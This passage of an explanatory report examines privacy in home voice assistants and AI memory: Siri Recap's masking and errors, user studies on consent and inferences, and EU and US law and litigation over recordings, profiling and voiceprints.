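This protects more than an anonymiser does, because a company receives neither the voice nor the words. But the protection depends on how the owner sets it up. Home Assistant also offers cloud speech recognition, and an owner who connects an online language model for more natural conversation sends it the text of the requests. Whatever the setup, some questions need outside information. Daniel can't get a list of restaurants open on Friday without asking some service, although that service needn't learn what Ruth said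 in March.

Local processing also moves the records rather than removing them. Whoever runs the computer may be able to see what everyone has asked, so Daniel might have more privacy from Amazon but less from Ruth.

How well the assistant works also depends on the computer it runs on. A cheap one may be slow to transcribe free-form speech, or work well only with a fixed set of commands. A powerful computer can run better models, but few people want to buy one for simple tasks like turning off the lights.

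### Siri Recap

Apple's Siri Recap listens to conversations around the wearer of an Apple Watch Series 12 or Ultra 4 and produces short summaries. It is a compromise between local and cloud processing. The feature was still in beta in early December 2026. It is off by default and won't initially be available in the European Union.

According to Apple, an isolated part of the watch's chip encrypts the audio and sends it to a similar part of the wearer's iPhone, which turns it into text. The iPhone shortens this text to less than half its length and removes filler words, repetition and signs of the speakers' tone. It then sends the shortened text, with some contextual information, to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which write the summary and return it. Apple says that the devices delete the audio after processing, that nobody can access it, and that the servers don't store the text.

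Siri Recap combines several kinds of masking in a product that people can test. It discards voices, doesn't label the speakers, and removes some of the mood from the text. It is also meant to leave out financial details, passwords and official identity numbers, but names can remain if someone says them aloud.

A conversation cut to half its length can still contain most of its facts. If Daniel wore the watch in the kitchen, Ruth's remark about Thai food could remain after every step and appear as a line in his Siri app. He could keep the summary or export it to another app, even if he had set Siri to delete its recaps after seven days.

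A CNN reporter used the feature for several weeks and described the results in *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), republished by IT Brief. One useful summary reminded the reporter of a musician they had recommended to a friend, and another gave a colleague the gist of a missed meeting. But many summaries were too vague to help, such as a note that there would be enough food at Thanksgiving. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of use, similarly found that the privacy safeguards made the feature less useful.

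The summaries also contained mistakes. Siri got an important health detail wrong when summarising a private conversation between the reporter and their husband, and confused a karaoke party with music trivia. When a friend described an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical, Siri identified the reporter as the producer. It also summarised dialogue from television and video games as if it were real conversation.

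The masking may cause some of these errors. A summary that doesn't keep track of who is speaking can easily attribute one person's story to another. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told CNN that much of a conversation's meaning lies in the tone and suggestions that Apple removes. Because the devices discard the audio, nobody can replay it to check what was said.

A second test found that the watch summarised conversations its wearer had no part in. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, set Siri Recap to run all day. In a café, it summarised a barista's conversations with other customers, including the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home, it summarised a therapy session Cox's partner was having and parts of a phone call in another room. Apple says the feature gives priority to conversations the wearer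 is taking part in, but it evidently doesn't exclude all others.

These are two reporters' experiences with beta software, so they don't show how often such errors happen. A reporter wearing the watch also can't check whether the audio is deleted. Apple says outside experts can verify its promises about the servers, and users can export a log of requests that includes those from the watch. But people nearby wouldn't learn from either that the watch is listening.

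Siri Recap gave the barista no signal that it was on. The watch has no recording light for the feature, which CNN says is because it isn't technically recording, and only the wearer is notified when a scheduled session starts or stops. The barista might have noticed Live Rewind, a related feature that shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text, because it plays a chime even when the watch is on silent and fills the screen with an animation.

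## Consent in the home and the objections to silent profiling

The barista whose conversations Siri summarised couldn't consent, because nothing showed that the watch was listening. Device owners have at least accepted the terms and can open the settings, but surveys and interviews since 2017 suggest that many don't know what their assistant keeps and that few use the controls.

### What early smart speaker owners knew

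For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) asked 17 smart speaker users in July 2017 to keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided against it. Many of the non-users distrusted the companies or saw little use for a speaker. The users had few concerns, but some of their reasons were weak, such as thinking that they weren't interesting enough to listen to or that no company could store that much audio. They rarely used the mute button or the voice history, which they found cumbersome.

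*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. A browser extension randomly selected up to five recordings from each person's history, so participants were judging real requests. Only 48% knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, and 56% didn't know they could review them. About 8% had ever deleted a recording, and fewer than 3% reviewed their history regularly.

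Some owners presumably didn't use the controls because they had no objection. Most owners had never worried about privacy with their speaker, and 55% didn't want to delete any of the recordings they heard. But owners found permanent storage unacceptable for 47% of the recordings, and nearly two thirds wanted companies to delete recordings after a fixed time, typically 28 days. Many therefore disliked a practice they hadn't known about, even though they considered most of their requests harmless.

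Both studies were done before Amazon and Google added automatic deletion. The survey also probably missed some of the most cautious owners, who wouldn't have installed the extension.

### What people know about assistants with memory

The newer studies mostly concern ChatGPT rather than home speakers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, many of them students, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some participants thought the assistant's memory lasted only for one conversation, while others thought it added their chats to the model's training data. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Someone who believes an assistant forgets everything when a chat ends may tell it things they would otherwise keep private.

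People may also leave privacy controls unused because they don't see them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot whose memory and training settings were behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT, and nobody looked for them. When a privacy panel displayed the same settings, eight people explored them and five used at least one. People may have used the panel because they thought the researchers wanted them to, but the result still makes it hard to treat an untouched setting as agreement.

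In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them. The researchers' tool read each person's exported chats and made guesses about their identity, personality, habits, interests, relationships and goals. Each person rated about 12 guesses, half of which they had picked themselves. The tool had added others that it classed as especially sensitive.

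Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one guess. Surprise seemed to matter a lot. Guesses that people found intrusive averaged 3.2 for comfort when they weren't surprising and 1.7 when they were. The participants were mostly young Americans who knew a lot about AI and had agreed to let a tool analyse their chats, so other people might be less comfortable. The tool also didn't show what ChatGPT had inferred.

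### Agreeing to an inference that doesn't exist yet

Consent normally requires people to know what they are agreeing to. When Ruth set up the Echo, she could agree to Amazon drawing conclusions about her, but she couldn't agree to the specific conclusion "likes Thai food" because Amazon hadn't drawn it yet, and she never saw it afterwards.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT saved over 95% of memories without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues found 96% in a much smaller group. Zaman and Hoque describe these memories as saved without consent, which goes further than their data, because people who don't ask an assistant to remember something may still be glad that it does.

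The best reply to this objection is that passive personalisation is only useful if the assistant doesn't ask each time. If Alexa questioned Ruth about every remark, it would be easier for her to set her preferences herself. People also don't expect their friends to ask permission before remembering what they like to eat. One participant in a later test of voice assistants said that buying such a device was "almost like implicit consent" (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022, *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*).

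This is a good reason for Alexa to save a preference without asking, but not to hide it afterwards. The objection is mainly one of principle, since it would apply even if every inference were accurate and welcome. The findings on surprise give it some practical support, because people might mind an inference less if they had expected it.

### One person agreeing for the household

Ruth accepted Amazon's terms, but Daniel, Ivy and Colin didn't. In the 2019 survey, 32% of the recordings were of someone else in the owner's household and 4% were of a guest. Owners were often more protective of these people than of themselves. Among those who wanted to delete a recording, 13.5% gave the presence of a child's voice as a reason, even when the child's request was as ordinary as an adult's.

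*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of major smart-home brands and found that companies that mention bystanders typically try to make the device owner responsible for them. The policies offer owners almost no practical help with this. Ruth would have to explain to Colin what the Echo records and infers, which she may not know herself.

Defenders of shared assistants can reply that households have ways to handle this. Voiceprints can separate Ruth's preferences from Daniel's, and a guest mode could answer Colin without saving his requests. Families also routinely agree on rules for things they share. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) cites research in which people who shared smart-home devices relied more on social norms than on access controls. This seems realistic, since few people would ask a visiting friend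 for formal consent.

But the system has to analyse Colin's voice to identify him as a guest, and someone has to remember to turn on a guest mode. Household rules only work if people understand the device. The reporter who tested Siri Recap in IT Brief usually asks people before recording them, but found this feature harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. The feature also stayed on until the reporter turned it off, so it captured private conversations by accident.

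Social norms also give less protection to people who depend on the device's owner. A nanny may not feel free to object if her employer saves her name in Gemini for Home. Owners also don't always discuss the recordings they find with the people in them. In the 2019 survey, only four owners had talked to someone about a recording of that person, and three of those cases involved children.

There is good evidence that assistants record people who never agreed to it. Whether someone else can agree for them is a question of principle that depends on their relationship. Parents normally make this decision for a nine-year-old, but Ruth has no authority to make it for Daniel or Colin.

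### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An assistant can keep using a wrong inference if nobody knows it exists. This objection has the strongest evidence of the four, at least that such mistakes occur. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Google labelled almost every new account a homeowner, and Dash and colleagues found little or no support for about 9% of ChatGPT's memories.

Monteiro and colleagues' study shows how such mistakes arise. People rated 77% of the tool's guesses as accurate, but 10% were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool treated details from a job advertisement that someone had pasted into a chat as facts about that person, and mistook a single request for a habit. It also drew conclusions about one person from chats that someone else had written on a shared account, which is much like assuming that Daniel likes Thai food.

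A correct statement can also become wrong over time. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits. For example, someone who complains about a week of bad sleep could end up with a record of a sleep disorder. None of these studies measures how long such mistakes last or how much harm they do.

Companies can reply that users should be able to edit their profiles. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to do this by answering, "chat, you're wrong". Editing would help people who check their profiles, but the 2019 survey suggests that few do. Those who reviewed their history were mostly curious or wanted to know what the assistant had misheard.

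Users would probably catch more mistakes if each answer listed the stored facts behind it. A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT shows which memory it has updated but not which one it has used.

In a shared home, though, the note could also reveal a secret. "Someone on this account is planning a birthday party" would spoil the surprise if Daniel were the one turning 40. Several pairs in the 2022 test raised this kind of worry without being asked about it specifically.

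### Using moods and habits to sell

If Alexa learns that Ruth orders takeaway when she sounds tired, it could suggest a quick recipe, or advertise an expensive restaurant when she is least likely to resist. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study feared that companies would use people's weaknesses in this way.

There is good evidence that companies use voice requests for advertising, but the studies covered here don't show a home assistant exploiting anyone's mood. Software is also still poor at detecting mood from the voice. The objection therefore rests mainly on a possible future harm and on the principle that a company shouldn't take advantage of people by using what it learns while helping them.

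Many people dislike even ordinary advertising based on their requests. In the 2019 survey, owners judged 49% of the recordings unacceptable for Amazon or Google to use for the company's own promotional offers, and 65% unacceptable to use for other companies' offers. The answers were nearly the same when the question specified transcripts instead of audio. This suggests that Google's promise to personalise advertisements only from the text of Google Assistant requests wouldn't reassure many owners.

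The best reply is that companies can limit how they use the information and still offer personalisation. Amazon could use Ruth's taste in food for restaurant suggestions but not for advertising, and could rule out using her mood for either. Some people also find targeted offers useful, and Ruth might like a discount on Thai food.

Such limits are better than banning personalisation, but people have to trust the company to follow them. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) wanted independent checks on whether companies delete conversations as promised. Limits on advertising would also be incomplete if the assistant sells things itself, since a suggestion to reorder groceries can be both help and a sales pitch.

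### Contextual integrity

One way to compare these cases is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer, and telling the employer would be wrong even if the illness weren't a secret.

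The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, information type and "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which someone shares the information. A change in any of these can break the norms that govern the flow.

When Ruth tells Alexa that she likes Thai food, she is both the subject of the information and its sender. Amazon is the recipient, and her purpose is to get a recipe. If Alexa uses that preference for her next recipe, little has changed. If Alexa uses it for Daniel's restaurant list, the result may annoy him, but it probably doesn't violate Ruth's privacy because he already knows what she likes. Passing the preference to an advertiser would change both the recipient and the purpose.

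In a more serious hypothetical case, Colin tells Ruth in the kitchen that he is looking for a new job, and the Echo picks this up in Follow-Up Mode. A week later, it suggests job websites to Daniel, who works with Colin. Daniel might now guess what Colin told Ruth as a friend. Under contextual integrity, this is a violation even though the information never reached an advertiser and Ruth had accepted the terms.

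The ratings in Monteiro and colleagues' study broadly fit the theory. The table shows people's average comfort, out of 5, with different uses of the guesses about them.

| Who would use the guess, and why | All guesses | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

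People were less comfortable when the recipient changed, and less comfortable sharing guesses about relationships than about interests. But the questions paired each recipient with one purpose, so the ratings don't show whether people objected to advertisers receiving the information or to its use for advertising.

The theory is less helpful where norms are not yet settled, and people have had little time to develop any for kitchen speakers that remember conversations. Norms can also change because people get used to something they never liked. If most households eventually accept that speakers build profiles of guests, a company could argue that this has become the norm. Someone who objects would then need other grounds, such as Colin's right to decide for himself.

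### Asking at set-up and asking aloud

The simplest way to get consent is to ask once, when someone first uses the assistant. This suits a clear choice, such as whether to create a voice ID, but works less well for inferences that Alexa might draw years later. People also may not read the question. The 2022 paper on voice assistants cites research in which only 17% of phone users paid attention to app permissions during installation.

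Alexa can also ask for consent aloud. Its Voice-Forward Consent feature lists the personal data a skill requests, such as a name and location, and the user answers "I approve" or "no". *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) argues that asking mid-conversation can undermine informed consent. The user has eight seconds to answer, hears little detail, and can't easily tell Alexa's own questions from a skill's speech. In Ruth's kitchen, Ivy might also be the one who says "I approve".

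The same researchers then asked experts from universities, industry and the public sector to rate possible improvements over two rounds. The experts agreed that Alexa should ask for consent in a different voice from the skill's, require a clear yes, explain how to withdraw consent, and let people withdraw it by voice. They saw less value in asking people to renew their consent regularly, which one expert thought would lead to fatigue. They preferred letting users set general rules once, though some doubted that a general rule would be specific enough to count as legal consent. These expert opinions concern sharing data with skills and don't show whether users understand what they approve.

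### Asking before saving

Zhang and colleagues propose that an assistant hold each new memory as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. Monteiro and colleagues suggest something similar for inferences, with each one shown next to the messages behind it. Both warn that too many requests would wear people out.

In a 2022 test, Malkin and colleagues asked 23 pairs of people to plan a dinner, a weekend and a holiday while a simulated assistant, secretly operated by a researcher, listened and showed suggestions on a screen. In the first session, the assistant asked for permission every time one of its apps was about to use something people had said. Everyone agreed that it asked too often, although the session lasted only five minutes.

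The researchers then tried two ways to reduce the number of requests. In one, people could set rules, such as always letting the weather app use locations. In the other, the assistant appeared to learn what they would allow. A slight majority preferred the learning version. The rules confused nearly half of the participants, often because they didn't know whether "always allow" applied to the app or to what they had just said. Those who preferred the rules wanted more control or didn't trust the assistant to decide for them. The learning version is an awkward solution to the problem of consent, since the assistant would infer what people agree to.

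The permission requests did offer some protection. The study included apps that asked for irrelevant information, such as a bedtime-story app that asked to use part of a conversation about something else. People refused most of these requests but allowed a little under a quarter of them, mainly because they weren't paying attention.

Asking before saving a memory would probably be less tiring, because assistants save memories much less often than the simulated apps requested data. The 65 people with stored memories in Dash and colleagues' audit had about 32 each on average, and the study required at least 90 days of active use. Even if ChatGPT had saved all 32 in 90 days, asking about each would have meant roughly one question every three days. Some users had far more memories than others, and a talkative family might get more questions. Still, such a low average rate makes it harder to argue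 that asking would defeat the purpose of personalisation. Alexa could also hold several questions for a quiet moment, or ask only about health, relationships and other sensitive subjects.

Dash and colleagues developed another approach, which warns people before they send a message that could lead to a sensitive memory and suggests a wording that hides the personal connection. Over 94% of the reworded messages hid that connection while keeping roughly the same meaning. This approach suits typing better than speech, because Ruth would already have said the sentence aloud by the time Alexa could suggest a different wording.

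### Reviews, separate settings and defaults

Sending people a short monthly list of new inferences would interrupt them less. It might also be seen by more of them than a page they have to find, though these studies didn't test such a list. In the 2022 test, only a minority opened the page where they could review the assistant's decisions, and many said they had forgotten about it.

Separate settings for each household member would let Ruth keep her preferences while Daniel opted out. But Alexa would have to recognise who is speaking, so Daniel might have to create a voiceprint to have less data stored about him. People also may not use such settings. In the 2019 survey, nobody mentioned Amazon's feature for adding other household members' accounts, and only one person mentioned Google's voice matching.

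Turning passive personalisation off by default would protect people who never open the settings, including guests, but people who would benefit from it may never find it. In the 2019 survey, 78% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion, but such answers are a poor guide to whether people will look for a setting. A compromise would be to leave personalisation on for things like music and food, and off for health, relationships and unrecognised voices. Monteiro and colleagues warn that people's views vary too much within each category for outright bans, so users would need to be able to change these defaults.

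People seem to value deletion more than most other controls. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), the odds that people would be more willing to use a chatbot were 60% lower when it offered a memory switch than when it offered deletion. Anonymous chats did about as well as deletion. On-device processing did worst, partly because people found it hard to understand, even though it can keep conversations away from the company altogether. People's willingness to use a chatbot with a particular control therefore doesn't show how well that control protects them.

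Automatic expiry needs no decision from Ruth or voiceprint from Colin. If Amazon had deleted both Ruth's remark and the stored preference for Thai food after 28 days, the typical limit that owners chose in 2019, the preference would have been gone two weeks before Daniel asked Alexa for a restaurant. Ruth would have to mention Thai food again from time to time to keep the preference stored, but she probably would if she still liked it.

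## What the law requires and how it has been enforced

No law in the European Union or the United States requires Amazon to delete a preference like Ruth's after 28 days. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest, since it lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. The United States has no general federal privacy law. People there have sued over voice assistants under laws against wiretapping, deception and the unauthorised collection of biometric data, and most of these cases concern recordings rather than what a company infers from them.

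### When European law requires consent

The EDPB's *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking* defines profiling as the automated analysis of personal data to assess things about a person, such as their behaviour, preferences or finances. A stored taste for Thai food fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling if the company has a legal basis for it, and three are relevant here. The processing may be necessary for a contract with the person. The person may have consented, which requires a free, specific and informed choice that they can later withdraw. Or the company may have a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh.

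A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Cuatrecasas' *New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection* explains that voice assistants generally store data on the device, so both laws apply to them. The exception covers streaming Ruth's request for a noodle recipe, but not using the recording for something else later.

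The EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants therefore treat four purposes separately. Carrying out a request needs no consent, but improving the service does, because Ruth can get her recipe without Amazon training its models on her voice. Recognising the speaker requires explicit consent. Profiling for advertising requires consent, according to CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, a law firm's summary of the draft. If personalised content is part of the service, however, the contract may be enough to allow profiling for it.

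To decide whether it is, the EDPB considers the nature of the service, what an average user would expect given how the company promotes it, and whether the service can work without personalisation. These tests conflict in Ruth's case. Amazon promotes Alexa+ as an assistant that learns people's preferences, so customers might expect it to remember a remark about food. But Alexa can find a restaurant without personalisation. Consent looks like the safer basis, although the guidelines don't settle a case like hers.

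The contract also covers only Ruth. A company can't rely on a contract with one person to process another person's data, so Amazon needs a different legal basis, probably legitimate interests, even to answer Colin's question about the weather. The table applies the guidelines to the family as if they lived in the EU.

| Use | Does Amazon need consent? | From whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the noodle request | No | – |
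| Keeping the taste for Thai food for later answers | Probably | Ruth |
| Using it for advertising | Yes | Ruth |
| Training models on the recording | Yes | Ruth |
| Creating a voice ID | Yes, explicitly | Each person, with a parent deciding for Ivy |
| Keeping a recording made by mistake | Nobody has agreed to it, so Amazon should delete it | – |

If a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, people can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If they object to direct marketing, it must always stop using their data for that purpose. According to Lexgo, a legal news site, the draft guidelines said that people should be able to use their rights by voice, whether or not they are registered users. Alexa+ does not let account holders delete recordings by voice.

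The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. A list of restaurants is clearly not such a decision, but in guidelines on online platforms, the EDPB (2025) accepted that a recommendation could be one if its consequences were serious enough. It also wrote that a platform should stop collecting data to profile a user while that user has chosen recommendations without profiling. The guidelines don't cover smart speakers, but applying the same principle to them would help someone who turns off Alexa's personalised advertisements and wants Amazon to stop building the profile too.

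European regulators have done more to explain these rules than to enforce them against voice assistants. In the best-known intervention, which was also about people listening to recordings, Hamburg's privacy regulator opened proceedings in August 2019 over Google's human reviewers. Google agreed to stop transcribing Assistant recordings across the EU for three months.

### Voiceprints and emotion recognition in Europe

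The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. According to Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines, this includes voiceprints, and consent to use one is freely given only if the assistant offers equivalent functions without it. Under the draft, voiceprints should also stay on the user's own device.

But an assistant has to analyse Colin's voice too to tell that he isn't Ruth. To address this, the EDPB says recognition should start only when a user asks for it, and shouldn't run on every voice the device hears. This would make passive enrolment hard to justify, because it starts before anyone has agreed.

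Guessing someone's mood from their voice falls under a newer law, the EU's AI Act. The law firm Reed Smith confirms that since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the Act days earlier. The changes extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Cooley explains, but didn't postpone this duty. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one extension in the same article, which gave existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated.

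The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice but not the words in a transcript. If Alexa labelled Ruth "annoyed" because of her tone, Amazon would have to tell her, and also Daniel, Ivy and Colin if Alexa analysed their voices. The duty wouldn't apply if the label came from her saying "I'm fed up with this", or if an assistant sounded sympathetic because the customer's team had lost.

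The duty is only to inform. The GDPR would still determine whether Amazon could keep the label. Colin would gain little from a notice in an app he doesn't have.

### Asking for an inference

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count. By the same reasoning, "likes Thai food" is Ruth's personal data even if Amazon inferred it. She can request a copy and have it corrected if it is wrong. Her right to move data to another company is narrower and doesn't cover inferences.

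Amazon would normally have a month to reply. It should give Ruth any surviving recording and transcript, the stored preference and any advertising interests, and explain what it uses them for. The Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service that people can generally also ask which companies received their data. If Amazon had shared her holiday plans with a music skill's developer, the reply should name that developer.

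The reply probably wouldn't show that her remark had changed Daniel's restaurant suggestions. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions with serious effects, but not of every answer an assistant gives. A reply can also be incomplete, as some of Amazon's were in the Alexa advertising study.

Daniel and Colin have the same right to their data, but exercising that right would be harder. Their requests are in Ruth's account, and Amazon could reply that it doesn't know which ones are theirs. They could give Amazon dates and times, or samples of their voices, though voice samples would give Amazon more biometric data just to find out what it already holds. Amazon would also have to keep Ruth's private requests out of the copy it sent them.

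California's privacy law is more explicit. It lists inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or other characteristics. In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that companies must disclose such inferences on request, including ones they generated themselves. They don't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the formula behind an inference.

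The California law has two gaps that matter for a kitchen speaker. The right to deletion covers information a company has collected from the consumer, so Amazon could argue that it doesn't have to delete conclusions it has drawn about her. The law also exempts "household data" from access, correction and deletion. It defines a household as people who live together and share devices or services, which describes Ruth's family well. Ruth should still be able to get records in her name, but Amazon could try to refuse a request for a preference it had linked only to the household.

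### The federal case over children's recordings

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and ignoring parents' requests to delete them. The case relied partly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects children under 13. The FTC believes the law doesn't let companies keep children's data forever, least of all to train their algorithms.

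Some of the allegations also concerned adults. The US Department of Justice alleged that Amazon had told users they could delete recordings, transcripts and location data, but sometimes failed to delete all of it and didn't tell them.

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and to delete inactive child profiles. It also had to notify users about the case and set up a privacy programme for location data. The FTC says the order bars Amazon from using location, voice or children's data to create or improve any data product once a customer has asked Amazon to delete that data.

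This last condition goes further than most settlements over recordings because it restricts what a company can learn from data as well as whether it can keep the data. But it applies after a deletion request, and Amazon's current help pages say the company may keep using systems it trained earlier. The condition wouldn't obviously remove a preference for Thai food that Alexa had stored before Ruth deleted her remark.

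The court entered the order in July 2023 with both sides' agreement, so no judge or jury decided whether the allegations were true. Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it had consulted the FTC before launching its children's service, and that it requires verifiable parental consent before a customer can turn the service on.

If Ivy used that service, Ruth or Daniel would have to give this consent. It is less clear whether COPPA applies when she talks to the ordinary Echo in the kitchen, because the law covers services aimed at children and companies that know they are dealing with a child. If the assistant guessed her age from her voice, Amazon could arguably have that knowledge.

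### Settlements over accidental recordings

Apple and Google have each settled a class action over recordings made when nobody had called the assistant. In the Apple case, users alleged that Siri accidentally recorded private conversations and that Apple paid contractors to listen to some of them, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the firms that represented the users.

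The case against Google was similar. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused Google of recording people without the wake word and sending recordings to outside contractors. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that they also alleged Google used the recordings to target advertisements.

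| | Apple Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $95 million | $68 million |
| Final approval | October 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Payment to each claimant | About $8 per device, for up to five devices | About $18 to $56 for buyers, and $2 to $10 for people recorded by mistake |
| Lawyers' share | Up to $29.6 million requested, including expenses | About $22.7 million, plus $1 million in costs |
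| Progress | Payments due from about 23 January 2026 | Payments can't start until the court enters judgment |

Apple and Google both denied wrongdoing, and neither case reached trial. The settlements therefore don't establish that either company recorded people illegally or used accidental recordings for advertising.

The amounts are also a poor guide to how strong the claims were. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawyers suing Apple had estimated it might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial. Apple settled for $95 million, about 6% of that. The plaintiffs may have doubted that they would win, or preferred a guaranteed payment to years of appeals. Individual payments were lower than the $20 per device first expected, which iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* attributes to a larger number of claims.

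In 2022 the judge in the Google case let people who had bought a Google device sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition. She refused to do the same for those with the strongest privacy complaint, the people whom the assistant had recorded by mistake or whose recordings a reviewer had heard. Google's settlement still pays people recorded by mistake, but less than it pays buyers.

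### The Alexa class action in Washington State

The Washington case against Amazon has gone further than the settled ones, and its rulings deal directly with households like Ruth's. In *Garner v. Amazon*, people with an Alexa device at home accused the company of secretly recording their conversations and misleading customers about what it did with the recordings. In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik let registered users across the country sue as a group under Washington's consumer protection law. He did not allow a group claim by people who lived with a device someone else had registered, because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

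In March 2026, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the registered users' claim without a trial (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Judge Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed that false activations happen and that it kept recordings and used them to improve its services.

The judge didn't decide whether Amazon had misled people on two other points, deletion and false activations. He assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had failed to delete some recordings on request and had kept transcripts after deleting the audio, but the claim failed because none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete anything. He made a similar assumption about Amazon's past disclosures on false activations, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read them.

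In April, the users asked the judge to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

Three people who hadn't registered a device did better and can continue with individual claims under wiretap laws. The judge rejected Amazon's argument that its terms bind everyone who uses Alexa on an account, because using a device that another person bought doesn't by itself mean accepting the buyer's contract.

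Whether a husband or wife counts as registered depends on how they set up the device. One plaintiff, Michael McNealy, bought a device with his wife and had given her permission to act for him with electronic equipment. The judge treated her as his agent, so Amazon's terms applied to him and his claim failed. Another plaintiff, Lorlie Tesoriero, said she left technical things to her husband, who apparently bought and set up the device himself. Her statement didn't prove that she had authorised him to accept a contract for her.

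Daniel's position is closer to Tesoriero's, since Ruth bought the Echo and set it up. If he had chosen it with her and asked her to register it for both of them, his position would be closer to McNealy's. Colin has no such link to Ruth's contract.

The judge also distinguished requests from accidental recordings. Someone who deliberately gives Alexa a command implicitly consents to being recorded, because the device can't work otherwise. Washington law protects a private conversation that triggers the device by mistake if it is more than a few unintelligible words, so a jury would have to consider the recordings one by one. Under federal law, the remaining questions include whether Amazon intercepts conversations intentionally when it knows that about one recording in 100 is a false activation.

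Knowing about accidental recordings can also weaken a person's claim. Tesoriero can't claim under Washington law for recordings made after she sued in 2021, because by then she knew about false activations and kept living with the device. By the same reasoning, if Colin reads about accidental recordings and still visits Ruth, he may have weaker protection than a guest who has never heard of them.

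Ruth's remark about Thai food would be a difficult case under these rules. She agreed to the recording if she was talking to Alexa, but if she was talking to Colin and Follow Up Mode picked it up, the recording resembles one made by a false activation. Ruth accepted Amazon's terms, but Colin didn't, and the judge's order doesn't address a microphone that stays open after a genuine request.

### Voiceprint claims in Illinois

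Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is the American law that most directly concerns voice recognition. Before collecting a person's voiceprint, a company must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get their written permission. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

In a case against Amazon, users who created a voice ID argue that they never gave proper permission. During set-up, Amazon asked them to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID", but the plaintiffs say no screen mentioned a voiceprint or biometric data. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let them represent everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Amazon acknowledged that about 1.18 million users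 with an Illinois billing address had enrolled by June 2023. At one negligent violation each, damages would be about $1.18 billion.

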